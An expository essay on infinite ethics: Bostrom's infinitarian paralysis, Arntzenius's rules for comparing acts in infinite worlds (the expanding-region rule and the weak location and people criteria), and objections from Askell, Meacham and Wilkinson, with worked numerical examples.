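# Arntzenius's "Utilitarianism, Decision Theory and Eternity" and Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis

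## Why infinite worlds threaten to make every act morally equal

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds containing infinitely many lives, pleasures, pains or other things of value. If the universe holds infinitely many happy and unhappy lives, theories that judge acts by the total value of the world seem unable to rank any act above any other. Nick Bostrom named this problem "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), a paper whose drafts go back to 2003. In *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014), Frank Arntzenius argues that such theories can still guide choice, provided they compare the expected effects of each act place by place or person by person instead of using the world's total value.

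These theories are forms of aggregative consequentialism, which judges acts right or wrong by their effect on the world's total value and builds that total from the values of the world's parts. Classical utilitarianism, which adds pleasure and subtracts pain, is a familiar example. Philosophers in this debate call the parts that bear value "locations". A location may be a person, a moment in a life or a region of space and time, as long as we can match it across possible worlds.

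The size of the universe is not a problem for these theories as long as it is finite. Suppose a hundred thousand other planets have had atrocities as bad as the Holocaust. The Holocaust is then a small fraction of all suffering, but it still adds millions of destroyed lives to the total, and under these theories the absolute amount is what matters. Bostrom argues that this reasoning fails once the total is infinite.

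### The argument for paralysis

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many good things, each worth at least some fixed positive amount, and infinitely many bad things, each bad by at least that amount. The minimum matters because infinitely many goods can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1. With the minimum, the total good and the total bad must both be infinite.

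Bostrom thought it likely that the actual world is of this kind. In the standard Big Bang model, a flat or "open" (negatively curved) universe is infinite if space has the simplest topology (roughly, the simplest overall shape). The data he cited favoured a flat or open universe. Such an infinite universe contains infinitely many planets. If each has some chance of giving rise to intelligent life, then with probability one there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people.

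Newer measurements are consistent with the curvature Bostrom relied on. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which combines a large survey of the distribution of matter with observations of the cosmic microwave background, puts the curvature parameter at 0.0021 ± 0.0011. Zero would mean a flat universe and a positive value an open one, so the result is compatible with flatness and leans mildly towards openness. The weak step is inferring from this that space is infinite. In *The Topology of the Universe* (2026), Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues call it a long-standing misconception that curvature determines whether space is infinite. Flat space allows 18 topologies, and in some of them space is finite, so a traveller who went far enough in one direction would come back to the start. Three decades of searches have found no definitive sign of such a shape, but they exclude only some of the possibilities.

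An infinite population could also arise over time. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Meacham notes that many physical theories give any reasonably sized region of space a tiny but non-zero chance, per unit of time, of forming a sentient individual. If time never ends, infinitely many such individuals will almost certainly exist, even if space is finite.

The other premises need less defence. Value is aggregative, so a canonically infinite world contains infinite amounts of both good and bad. Human beings can change only a finite amount of either. In cardinal arithmetic, the standard mathematics for the sizes of infinite collections, adding a finite number to an infinite one leaves the infinite number unchanged. So neither saving a thousand people nor murdering them increases the world's total good or bad.

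Subtracting the bad from the good doesn't help either, because the balance has no definite value. If infinitely many locations are worth +1 and infinitely many are worth −1, the sum depends on how the terms are grouped. The sum (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + ... grows without limit because every bracket equals 1, while (1 − 1 − 1) + (1 − 1 − 1) + ... falls without limit because every bracket equals −1. Both groupings use all the same terms, and nothing in the arithmetic favours either one.

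It follows that no act anyone can perform makes the world better or worse than any other act would. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis, and he regards it as a reductio of any theory that implies it, since causing a genocide would be no worse than preventing one. (He notes that one philosopher, Quentin Smith, seems to accept the conclusion.) The total good and the total bad each stay the same whatever anyone does, which looks like equality, but the balance between them is undefined, so the acts are closer to incomparable than equal. In *Infinite aggregation and risk*, Wilkinson (2020) describes the problem in terms of undefined sums, none of which is greater than another. In either case, the theory doesn't help an agent decide what to do.

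Doubting that the world is infinite does not avoid the problem, because of how these theories deal with uncertainty. An act leads to a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. The standard rule is to choose the act whose prospect has the highest expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks there is only one chance in a million that the world is canonically infinite. The expected value of famine relief is then 0.999999 times some finite number plus 0.000001 times an undefined one, which is undefined. The expected value of causing a famine is undefined for the same reason. This holds for any probability above zero, and nobody has the evidence to justify zero. The open question about the topology of space therefore does little to protect these theories.

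The threat extends beyond total utilitarianism. It also affects average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by well-being per person. The average can be finite in an infinite population, but helping one person doesn't change it. If one person's well-being rises by 1,000 units, the average over a group of a million people that includes that person rises by 0.001. Over a billion people it rises by 0.000001, and as the group grows towards the whole population, the increase approaches zero. Mixtures of total and average utilitarianism have the same problem, as do prioritarian views, which give extra weight to the worst off. Many people hold a looser combination in which the general good counts alongside promises, family ties and prohibitions on harming others. Bostrom argues that in an infinite world, the part of such a view concerned with promoting well-being gives no guidance, and the remaining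 parts may or may not give sensible guidance without it.

Infinite value is harder for an aggregationist to avoid than for someone offered Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that any chance of an eternity in Heaven outweighs every earthly loss. Someone who finds this absurd can reply that they do not want Heaven infinitely much. Aggregationists cannot reply this way, because they hold that a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts, and this theory itself fixes the infinite value.

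### What a repair would have to do

Bostrom divides the theory into four components to see which could be changed. One specifies which things are good or bad and by how much. He sees little to gain from changing it, because a canonically infinite world has infinitely many instances of whatever one values, whether pleasure, virtue or democratic government. The other three are formal rules. The domain rule specifies which parts of the world to count, by default all of them. The aggregation rule specifies how to combine the local values, by default as a cardinal sum. The selection rule determines which acts are right given the result, by default those with the highest expected value.

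The most obvious response is probably to change the domain rule and count only what one's act affects. If a person can affect only finitely many locations, the infinite remainder drops out. Bostrom replies that the agent would then be obliged to do good while knowing that it does not make the world any better, which is an odd position for a consequentialist. His more serious objection is that the agent should give some non-zero probability to current physics being wrong in a way that lets human acts influence infinitely many locations. The expected value of the changes is then undefined as well, and the paralysis returns.

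Bostrom sets four tests for a repair, and ending the paralysis is only the first. A repair must also avoid fanaticism, by which he means letting remote chances of infinite value override everything else. One possible rule would first maximise the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, and use finite values only to break ties. Under that rule, an act that raised the chance of an infinite good by 0.00000000000001 per cent would be right even if it were certain to destroy a million human species.

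A repair must also keep the spirit of the theory. Discounting value by its distance from the agent could remove some infinities, but it would imply that suffering matters less because it is far away, which few utilitarians would want to accept.

The last test is whether a repair distorts ordinary deliberation. Bostrom's example is a rule under which agents ignore every possibility involving infinite value. A research council using this rule must choose between two teams of physicists, one studying a theory on which the world is canonically infinite and the other a theory on which it is finite. Funding does more good if the theory being studied is true, and the first team has the slightly stronger application. The council still funds the second team, because its calculation excludes the worlds in which the first team's theory is true.

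*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) observes that some philosophers think a moral theory should handle every hypothetical situation, so infinite worlds would matter to them even if ours were finite. Bostrom allows for a weaker standard, under which a theory may fail in far-fetched cases if it gives sensible advice in realistic ones. The unrepaired theory fails even this standard, because every real decision involves a non-zero chance that the world is infinite.

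### Ranking worlds without adding them up

Arntzenius builds on a repair that changes the aggregation rule and belongs to an older line of work. According to Lauwers and Vallentyne's *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004), in the 1920s Frank Ramsey came across the problem of adding up well-being over endless time, economists developed it, and philosophers twice rediscovered it. In 1997 Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan published a set of principles that compare two infinite worlds directly, without giving either a total.

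Their starting point, the Basic Idea, applies to worlds with exactly the same locations. If one world is better than the other on every finite set of locations, it is better overall. A world with values 2, 2, 2, ... is then better than one with 1, 1, 1, ..., although cardinal arithmetic gives both the same infinite sum. But the principle is too cautious. Compare 2, 2, 2, 2, ... with 1, 3, 1, 1, .... The first world is better at every location except the second, but because it is worse on the finite set containing only that location, the Basic Idea does not rank the two worlds.

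A strengthened version, SBI1, lets a world count as better even if it is behind on some finite sets of locations, provided later gains make up the difference. The first world is better if any finite set of locations can be expanded, by adding finitely many more, so that the first world is ahead and stays ahead however the set grows after that. (The original wording also requires a lead of some fixed minimum size, to deal with sums that converge.) In the example, 2, 2, 2, ... is ahead by at least one unit on any set of three or more locations. Lauwers and Vallentyne proved that SBI1 is equivalent to a rule that is much easier to use, which adds up all the gains in moving from one world to the other, adds up all the losses separately, and compares the two totals. Here the gains are infinite and the loss is 1.

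When gains and losses are both infinite, SBI1 gives no answer. In Bostrom's example, an immortal can have either of two lives, with daily well-being of 3, 2, 3, 2, ... or 4, 0, 4, 0, .... The first life is worse by one unit on infinitely many days and better by two units on infinitely many others. Yet it seems clearly preferable, and a likely reason can be seen in the running totals.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
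|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life, total so far | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Second life, total so far | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

From the fourth day on, the first life is always ahead in total well-being. SBI2 generalizes this observation using the order of the days. It has the same form as SBI1 but covers only bounded regions, such as unbroken stretches of time, and the larger bounded regions that contain them. Any stretch of at least four days contains more well-being in the first life than in the second, so the first life is better. The principle works even for someone who has always existed and so has no first day from which to start a running total.

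### Why a ranking is not enough

Bostrom grants that these verdicts are plausible but raises three complaints. One is about the order that SBI2 relies on. Days and places arguably have a natural order, but people do not, and most utilitarians have thought that people and their experiences are what matter. He imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. In one version the guests' well-being, room by room, runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...; in the other it runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, .... SBI2 ranks the first version higher. But both versions have infinitely many guests at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so the guests could turn one into the other by swapping rooms, without making anyone happier or unhappier. Bostrom allows that a utilitarian might accept this as a fairly minor concession. He also considers retreating to SBI1, which doesn't use order, but SBI1 cannot rank the immortal's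 two lives. SBI1 also faces the hotel puzzle if the rooms are the locations. It too ranks the first version higher, because no room is worse in that version and infinitely many are better.

Bostrom next objects that the ranking has gaps. The principles cover only some pairs of worlds whose locations differ, and no pairs in which a single location has infinite value. He adds a stranger case, in which an endless series of locations is followed by a second series that has a last member but no first. One world is better by one unit at every location in the first series and worse by one unit at a single location in the second. SBI2 cannot rank the pair, because no bounded region around that single location reaches the first series. SBI1 can, because the gains are infinite and the loss is only 1, so the case is less damaging than it looks. But if the losses fall on infinitely many locations in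 the second series, SBI1 cannot rank the worlds either.

Even a ranking without gaps would face the complaint that matters most for Arntzenius. These principles could only produce an ordinal ranking of worlds from better to worse, but an agent choosing under uncertainty needs a cardinal measure of how much better one world is than another. Meacham gives the simplest example. An agent must choose between the middle of three ranked outcomes for sure and an even chance of the best or the worst. If the outcomes are worth 100, 10 and 0, the gamble has an expected value of 50 and the agent should take it. If they are worth 11, 10 and 0, its expected value is 5.5 and the agent should refuse. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine which option the agent should choose.

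When outcomes are finite, we can compare a gamble with a sure thing by calculating with their values. Wilkinson gives a case where the outcomes are infinite and this fails. The sure thing is a world with values 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The gamble gives even odds of a world with 2 at every location or a world with 0 at every location. Everyone agrees that the world of all 2s is best and the world of all 0s is worst. But the best world exceeds the sure thing by 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + ..., and the sure thing exceeds the worst world by 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + .... Both differences are infinite and, in cardinal arithmetic, equal, so we have no usable numbers for weighing the gamble against the sure thing.

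John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed economists how to construct cardinal numbers from a person's preferences among gambles. Bostrom points out that this method does not help here, because it requires a ranking of gambles, and a moral ranking of gambles over infinite worlds is what is missing. He also rejects the suggestion that ethics should define the right act as the one that actually leads to the best world and leave the problem of uncertainty to others. People never know all the consequences of what they do, so a theory that only an omniscient person could apply does not end the paralysis.

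We therefore need a way to rank acts whose outcomes are uncertain. Bostrom explored giving each world a value in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Arntzenius compared the acts directly, without giving each world a total value. Meacham describes this as the first detailed proposal of its kind.

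## How Arntzenius compares acts in infinite worlds

### Hyperreal values and the choice of ultrafilter

Agents could still calculate expected values as usual if every infinite world had a number precise enough to reflect one extra happy day. Bostrom describes, but does not endorse, a way to supply such numbers using the hyperreals. We can write a hyperreal as an endless sequence of real numbers, and we add two hyperreals term by term. Sequences that agree from some point onwards represent the same hyperreal. This rules out the simplest plan, using a world's list of values as its number. Worlds with the values 1, 1, 1, ... and 1, 3, 1, 1, ... differ in only one place, so they would get the same number, and finite improvements would still make no difference to a world's number.

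Bostrom therefore uses running totals. The world 1, 1, 1, ... gets the number (1, 2, 3, 4, ...), an infinite quantity written ω. The world 1, 3, 1, 1, ... gets (1, 4, 5, 6, ...), which is ω + 2, because every entry from the second onwards is 2 higher. Expected values are calculated from these numbers in the ordinary way. Suppose one act leads for certain to the world worth ω + 2. Another leads with probability p to the world worth ω, and otherwise to 1, 4, 1, 1, ..., which is worth ω + 3. The second act has an expected value of ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better than the first exactly when p is below 1/3.

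Two worlds are harder to compare when neither running total stays ahead. A world with values 1, −1, 1, −1, ... has running totals (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). If the same pattern starts a day later, the values are 0, 1, −1, 1, ... and the running totals are (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first world's total is larger at every odd position and the second's at every even position. To compare them, we need an "ultrafilter", which fixes which infinite sets of positions count as almost all of them. A set that leaves out only finitely many positions always counts. If the positions are split into two infinite sets, exactly one of them counts, and these choices must be consistent with each other. The first world is better under ultrafilters that count the odd positions and worse under those that count the even positions.

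Bostrom compares a world of 0s with the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ..., whose running totals cycle through 1, −1 and 0. The second world is better, worse or equally good, depending on which third of the positions is in the ultrafilter.

Arntzenius objects that this choice is arbitrary. Nothing about the two worlds supports one ultrafilter over another, yet the choice would determine which world is morally better. Bostrom grants that this arbitrariness may be undesirable in the foundations of a theory of value, but adds that a defender could call it a virtue, since our intuitions about these pairs are also indeterminate.

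Toby Ord's more recent version of the method, in *Evaluating the Infinite*, avoids the objection but leaves gaps in the ranking. Ord also builds hyperreals from running totals, but he counts a claim as determinately true only if it holds on every ultrafilter. This removes the arbitrary choice of ultrafilter, and neither of the two alternating worlds is determinately better than the other. The resulting ranking exactly matches that of the "overtaking criterion" in economics, on which one stream of value is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead. Such gaps are hard to avoid. Ord cites mathematical results showing that any ranking that respects every local improvement and ignores any reshuffling of finitely many values either has gaps or depends on the axiom of choice. That axiom asserts that certain mathematical objects exist without providing a way to specify one.

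Ord's method also needs a starting point for its running totals. Time may have a first moment, but physicists generally hold that space has no privileged centre, and Ord does not see how to apply the method to a set of persons.

Ord observes that a finite change to an infinite sum makes a determinate difference even when the total is indeterminate, which suggests a different way forward. For example, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is positive on some ultrafilters and negative on others, but adding 7 to any one term raises it by exactly 7 on all of them.

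### The expanding-region rule

Arntzenius first takes the average value within each location, then compares acts by the differences between these averages, rather than averaging the totals of whole worlds. Every average is finite because each location holds a finite amount of value.

This order of calculation settles the case that the ranking of worlds could not, where the sure thing was 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and the gamble gave even odds of 2 everywhere or 0 everywhere. The gamble is better because its expected value is 1 at every location, which equals the sure thing's value at half the locations and exceeds it by 1 at the rest. The method also gives the threshold of p = 1/3 in Bostrom's example. The acts there differ in expected value only at the second location, which is worth 3 under the first act and 4 − 3p under the second. As Wilkinson points out, taking expected values of Bostrom's hyperreals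 is equivalent, since averaging several running totals gives the same result as keeping a running total of the averages.

When one act is better at infinitely many locations and worse at infinitely many others, we still need a way to combine the differences. Arntzenius's main proposal, which we can call the expanding-region rule, uses regions of space and time. Meacham explains it in detail.

The comparison starts with a finite region in each outcome that either act might produce. These regions must have the same size and shape, and they must be counterparts, meaning that they correspond to one another across possible worlds. Arntzenius relies on the correspondence we use in ordinary talk, as when we ask what would have happened in this room if the window had been open. Each region then expands to include everything within a fixed distance of its current edge, in space and in time. The distances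 are the same in every outcome, so the regions continue to match. A series of regions built this way is an acceptable sequence.

At stage n of such a sequence, add up the value inside the region in each outcome, then weight the results by their probabilities. For an act A this gives

Eₙ(A) = P(o₁ given A) × V(Rₙ in o₁) + P(o₂ given A) × V(Rₙ in o₂) + ...,

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes and V(Rₙ in o₁) is the value inside the nth region in outcome o₁. Act A is better than act B if, for every acceptable sequence, there is some positive number x and some stage after which Eₙ(A) is always greater than Eₙ(B) + x.

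Each condition in this definition prevents a particular kind of error. Even growth prevents us from determining the result by choosing which places to count. Of the immortal's two lives, 3, 2, 3, 2, ... and 4, 0, 4, 0, ..., the second would rank higher if we could keep adding three odd-numbered days for every even-numbered one, but we can't do that when the days we count must form an unbroken stretch.

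The fixed margin x rules out leads that shrink to zero. If A is better by 1 at one location and worse by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at the next ones, its total lead shrinks from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and tends to zero. A is ahead at every stage, but the total gains and losses are equal, so A does not count as better under the rule. Under the hyperreal method, A would be infinitesimally better.

The rule also requires the same ranking from every starting point, so it needs no privileged centre. Consider a line of locations, endless in both directions, with values ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... If we start at the location worth −1 and expand evenly in both directions, the totals are −1, −3, −5, .... If we start at the location worth 1, they are 1, 3, 5, .... Bostrom uses these figures to show that the hyperreal value of such a line depends on where the count begins. The expanding-region rule does not rank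 the line against a line of 0s, because different acceptable sequences give different rankings.

In relativistic spacetime, distance and time are combined in a measure called the "interval", and the points within one unit of interval from a given point form an infinite region. Meacham reports that Arntzenius picks out the regions differently in that setting.

### Two more cautious rules

Under the expanding-region rule, how value is arranged in space and time matters morally. Arntzenius also describes two rules that avoid this by using a sum only when the order of adding doesn't affect it.

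The order in which differences in well-being are added can change which act comes out better. In an example from Meacham, an agent can leave an endless series of babies with well-being of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... or bring them all to 0. In the order listed, the differences add up to about 0.69 in favour of leaving the babies alone. They add up to about −0.11 if we take five negative terms after each positive one. The two cautious rules therefore don't rank these acts. The expanding-region rule does if the babies stand in a line in the order listed, because the total for every growing stretch of the line approaches 0.69.

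The weak location criterion compares acts A and B by dividing space and time into locations, subtracting B's expected value from A's at each one, and adding the differences. In the wording Wilkinson quotes, A is better than B if and only if this sum is "absolutely convergent and > 0". A sum is absolutely convergent if it stays finite even when every term is made positive, which guarantees that the order of addition doesn't change the result. Arntzenius describes the criterion only briefly. Meacham makes it more concrete by assuming that the locations are finite, non-overlapping regions that together cover all of space and time.

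The weak people criterion has the same form, but it adds over people. It assigns a value to each person's whole life, then compares the expected values of those lives under the two acts. Some people exist only if the agent chooses one act, so the rule needs a value for never existing, and Arntzenius briefly considers using zero. Meacham illustrates this with a choice between giving a lonely child a happy sister or an unhappy brother. The child's life is worth 2 either way, the sister's would be worth 2 and the brother's −2. The sister's existence is a gain of 2 and the brother's non-existence is another gain of 2, so giving the child a sister is better by 4.

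Arntzenius formulates one rule for regions and another for people, and so leaves open which kind of value bearer ultimately matters. Jonsson (2021) calls this question the locations problem in *Infinite utility*.

Wilkinson and Meacham read the cautious rules differently when one act is better by an infinite amount. Wilkinson takes "convergent" literally, so the weak location criterion gives no verdict if the sum grows to infinity. On his reading, the criterion could not even rank a world of 2s above a world of 1s, a case that Vallentyne and Kagan's most basic principle handles. Meacham takes both rules to allow infinite sums, citing an extended notion of convergence that Arntzenius introduces a page or two before the passage Wilkinson quotes. If "convergent" has that extended sense in the quoted passage too, Meacham's reading fits the wording. Wilkinson drops the restriction in his own version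 of the approach and expects the change to be uncontroversial.

### Three choices worked through

In Wilkinson's rescue case, an agent can save either one person or five others from a painful death, and the choice does not affect the infinitely many other people who exist. A rescued person has a value of 1 and a person who dies has a value of 0. Saving the five is therefore worse by 1 for one person, better by 1 for each of five people and the same for everybody else. These differences add up to 4 in any order, so both cautious rules rank saving the five higher. The expanding-region rule does too, because every growing region eventually contains all six people, and from then on the total value in the region is 4 higher if the agent saves the five.

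The comparison also works under uncertainty. Suppose the attempt to save the five succeeds only with probability q, and all six people die if it fails. The attempt is then better by 5q − 1, so the agent should make it if q is above 1/5. Expected value would give the same answer if these six people were the only ones in existence.

The next choice affects everyone. An agent can either leave infinitely many people at 2 or take a gamble with a 1/3 chance of putting them all at 3 and a 2/3 chance of putting them all at 1. Each person's expected value under the gamble is (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1) = 5/3, so the sure thing is better by 1/3 per person. If the people are evenly spaced and stay where they are whatever the agent does, the sure thing's expected total in a region of N people is higher by N/3. This difference grows without limit as the region expands, so under the expanding-region rule the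 agent should decline the gamble. The cautious rules lead to the same result on Meacham's reading but to no result on Wilkinson's, because 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. If the chance of winning were above 1/2, each person's expected value would exceed 2 and the gamble would be better.

Bostrom's Example 7 is harder. Its three worlds, read here as possible lives of one immortal, have these daily values:

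- w12: 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, ..., or n + 3 on day n
- w13: 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, ..., or n on day n, with 4 extra on every third day
- w2: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...

Act A leads to w13 for certain. Act B leads to w12 with probability p and otherwise to w2. Since w12 is better than w13 and w2 is worse, Bostrom asks how large p must be for B to be at least as good as A.

On day n, B's expected value is p(n + 3) + (1 − p), which simplifies to pn + 2p + 1. A's value is n + 4 on every third day and n on the other days. On those other days, A's value minus B's is (1 − p)n − 2p − 1. This difference is negative at first, but if p is below 1, it grows without limit as n increases, so A is worse on only finitely many days. With p = 0.9, the totals from day 1 are as follows.

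| Day | 3 | 10 | 20 | 29 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, total so far | 10 | 67 | 234 | 471 | 505 | 1,910 |
| B, expected total so far | 13.8 | 77.5 | 245 | 472.7 | 502.5 | 1,815 |

A moves ahead of B on day 30 and stays ahead. A stretch of days that starts later eventually grows to include the early days too, so every acceptable sequence gives the same result. With p = 0.999, A doesn't move ahead until day 3,330, but it again stays ahead. The expanding-region rule therefore ranks A above B for every p below 1. When p equals 1, B is better because it leads to w12 for certain, and w12 gains 5 units on w13 every three days.

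The rule lets a one-in-a-billion chance of w2 outweigh a near-certain improvement. This may seem reckless, but the two stakes grow at different rates. Choosing w12 over w13 gains an average of 5/3 of a unit per day, while ending up with w2 loses at least n − 1 units on day n, so the expected loss eventually exceeds the expected gain however small the probability of w2. Expected value has the same implication for finite lives. With p = 0.9, someone with 29 days to live should choose B and someone with 30 or more should choose A. The rule gives the same verdict for an endless life as for every sufficiently long finite one.

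The cautious rules do less well here. If the locations are days, the differences sum to infinity in A's favour in any order, so the weak location criterion favours A on Meacham's reading but does not rank the acts on Wilkinson's. When p equals 1, each act is better on infinitely many days, and the criterion cannot rank them on either reading. The weak people criterion cannot rank the acts for any p, because there is only one person, whose lifetime total is infinite under both.

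### Why ordinary choices escape paralysis

Most decisions resemble the rescue more than Example 7. Meacham reports Arntzenius's observation that people like us mostly expect our acts to affect only a finite region. If we compare two acts location by location, they have the same expected value everywhere outside that region, so the infinite remainder of the world cancels out.

Suppose the agent who thinks there is one chance in a million that the world is canonically infinite can fund famine relief that would save a thousand lives, each worth 1, in either kind of world. The standard expected value was undefined, but under Arntzenius's rules the expected difference in value between relief and doing nothing is (0.999999 × 1,000) + (0.000001 × 1,000) = 1,000. The sum has finitely many non-zero terms, so their order does not matter and the dispute about infinite sums does not arise. Any growing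 region also includes all the affected people after finitely many steps. Under all three rules, the agent should therefore provide the relief, without needing to estimate how large the universe is.

The agent does not even need to be sure that distant places are unaffected. If an act is as likely to improve a remote location as to harm it by the same amount, the expected difference there is still zero.

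## Should value be counted by person or by region of space and time?

In a finite world, it makes no difference whether we add up value person by person or place by place, because both methods reach the same total. In an infinite world, they can give opposite answers. James Cain published an example in 1995. Infinitely many immortal people, spread evenly through space, all start out happy. Then one of them begins to suffer, and the suffering spreads outwards in a growing sphere, so that everyone it reaches suffers forever. In a second world, everyone starts out suffering and a sphere of happiness spreads in the same way. At every moment, the first world has infinitely many happy people and only finitely many who suffer, so it is better at each moment. But each person in it is happy for a limited time and then suffers forever, so it is worse for everybody.

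The expanding-region rule does not rank Cain's two worlds, because its verdict depends on how the region grows. If the region grows quickly through space and slowly through time, it contains mostly people the sphere has not yet reached. If it grows slowly through space and quickly through time, it contains mostly people inside the sphere. Askell (2018) points this out in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* and constructs a case in which the rule does give an answer, but one that conflicts with the interests of the people involved.

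In Askell's case, an endless sea contains infinitely many islands with four people on each. In the first world, three people on every island are happy and one is miserable, and in the second these numbers are reversed. The first world therefore has more happiness in every region that contains whole islands, so the expanding-region rule ranks it higher. But the same people live in both worlds, on different islands. One infinite group is happy in both, another is miserable in both, and a third is miserable in the first world and happy in the second. This is possible because an infinite group can be spread out to fill either one place or three on every island. The second world is therefore better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody.

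According to the Pareto principle for persons, such a world is better overall. A matching principle applies to regions, and no rule can satisfy both. Arntzenius acknowledges that his main rule violates the principle for persons. Askell regards this as a refutation, because ethics is about how people fare, not how their well-being is distributed across space and time.

### Population Density

Meacham raises the same objection with a case called Population Density. Infinitely many people, all alive at the same time, need somewhere to live. One option puts a person in every cubic metre of space, where life is so cramped that each has a well-being of 1/1000. The other gives each person a cubic kilometre and an idyllic life with a well-being of 1000. A cubic kilometre contains a billion cubic metres, so it holds 1,000,000 units of value under the dense option and 1,000 under the sparse one. Since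 large regions hold about a thousand times more value under the dense option, the expanding-region rule requires the agent to choose it, even though everyone would be a million times better off under the sparse one.

Total utilitarianism is often criticised for preferring a huge population with barely worthwhile lives to a smaller, happier one. Population Density raises a different problem, because the same people exist whichever option the agent chooses. For any finite number of people, total utilitarianism would favour the sparse option. For example, a billion people would have a total well-being of one million if crammed together and one trillion if spread out. The expanding-region rule favours the dense option because it approaches the infinite case through ever larger volumes of space rather than ever larger groups of people.

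Bostrom's hotel example, where swapping rooms changed the ranking, raised a milder version of this worry. The result in Population Density is harder to accept, because the arrangement of people in space outweighs a loss to every one of them.

One of Meacham's more technical objections is that a universe might consist of several disconnected spaces, and a region that starts in one would never grow into the others. Suppose there are two spaces, and an act harms infinitely many people in one while the other is empty. A region that starts in the empty space never includes any of the harm. Because the rule requires the same result from every starting point, it does not rank the act as worse. The rule can be amended to require each starting region to include part of every space, which fixes the problem unless there are infinitely many spaces. In that case, adding a band of fixed width in each space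 would make the region infinite at the first step.

Uncertainty about the structure of spacetime is harder to deal with. The rule compares regions of the same size, but Newtonian physics measures distance and time separately and relativity does not. An agent unsure which is true therefore has no common measure of size. Meacham considers matching regions only between outcomes with the same kind of spacetime. This usually works, but it can fail if the agent thinks the act and the structure of spacetime are linked. Suppose an agent can leave infinitely many people at 2 or reduce them all to 1, and thinks Newtonian physics is 90 per cent likely given the first act and 50 per cent likely given the second. The amended rule lets us choose regions that hold ten times as many people in the relativistic outcomes as in the Newtonian ones. For each person in the Newtonian region, leaving people alone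 then scores (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 20) = 3.8, and harming them scores (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5. Other choices of region give the opposite result, so the rule does not rank the acts. If the agent thinks that space may have no distances at all, the problem arises even without such a link.

### Direct difference taking

Meacham's own rule, direct difference taking, leaves space out of the calculation. It applies to whatever the underlying moral theory treats as bearing value. If whole lives bear value, we match the people in each outcome one to one with those in the others, and assign a well-being of 0 to anyone missing from an outcome. We then subtract each person's expected well-being under act B from their expected well-being under act A, and add up the differences. Act A is impermissible if there is an available act B for which this sum is negative, or minus infinity, whatever order we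 add in. All other acts are permissible. In Population Density, each person is better off by 999.999 under the sparse option, so the dense option is impermissible.

For whole lives, direct difference taking is close to the weak people criterion as Meacham reads it. The two rules can disagree if the bearers of value are shorter episodes, such as minutes of pleasure. Suppose infinitely many babies each live for three minutes. Giving each baby all its sweets at once produces 2, 0 and 0 units of pleasure in the three minutes, and rationing them produces 1, 1 and 1. The weak people criterion adds up each life first and favours rationing, which gives each baby one more unit. Direct difference taking compares the minutes separately. There are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so the sum depends on the order in which they are added, and both options are permissible.

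Arntzenius's main rule is more decisive when people stand at equal intervals along a line that is endless in both directions. Suppose the agent can either give 9 to everyone on the right half of the line and 0 to everyone on the left, or give 1 to everyone. Compared with equality, the first option gains 8 for each person on the right and loses 1 for each person on the left. As a region grows evenly in both directions, the total gains come to exceed the total losses, so the expanding-region rule requires the unequal option. If we replace the 9 with 1.1, each person on the right gains only 0.1, and the rule requires equality. Starting the region far out on one side delays these results but doesn't change them.

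Direct difference taking permits both options in both versions. When everyone on the right gets 9, we can make the sum fall without limit by adding ten losses of 1 for every gain of 8, or make it rise by alternating them. When they get 1.1, we can make it rise by adding eleven gains of 0.1 for every loss of 1. Both options would still be permitted if everyone on the right got nine million, which is hard to accept.

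Meacham replies that we prefer the unequal option only because we think of the two halves of the line as having equally many people, and he doubts that we should rely on this intuition for infinite groups. Moving people around gives his doubts some support. If those on the left stood ten times closer together, each gain of 8 would come with ten losses of 1, and the expanding-region rule would require equality, even though the people and their levels of well-being would be the same. The rule can settle the endless-line case only because it depends on where people are, which is also why it gives the wrong answer in Population Density.

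### The cost of counting by people

Askell argues that most of the gaps left by counting by people cannot be filled, even by a better rule. Her argument assumes the Pareto principle for persons and that "at least as good as" is transitive, so that rankings never run in a circle. It also assumes that a ranking depends on the pattern of well-being and not on which people occupy it, and that any people could have occupied the pattern in any arrangement.

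Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, adapts the argument to a simple case. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and an agent must let either every second person die (world A) or every fifth (world B). Suppose B is at least as good as A. Now imagine worlds A* and B*, which have the same patterns of life and death as A and B, but with the people in new positions that are the same in both. As the patterns are unchanged, B* is at least as good as A*. There are infinitely many people with each combination of fates, so we can choose the new positions to meet two conditions:

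- Everyone who lives in B also lives in A*, and so do some people who die in B. By the Pareto principle, A* is better than B.
- Everyone who lives in B* also lives in A, and so do some people who die in B*. By the Pareto principle, A is better than B*.

Then A* is better than B, B is at least as good as A, A is better than B*, and B* is at least as good as A*. This would make A* better than itself, so B cannot be at least as good as A. A similar argument shows that A cannot be at least as good as B. A and B are therefore incomparable, and would remain so even if B let only every 99th person die.

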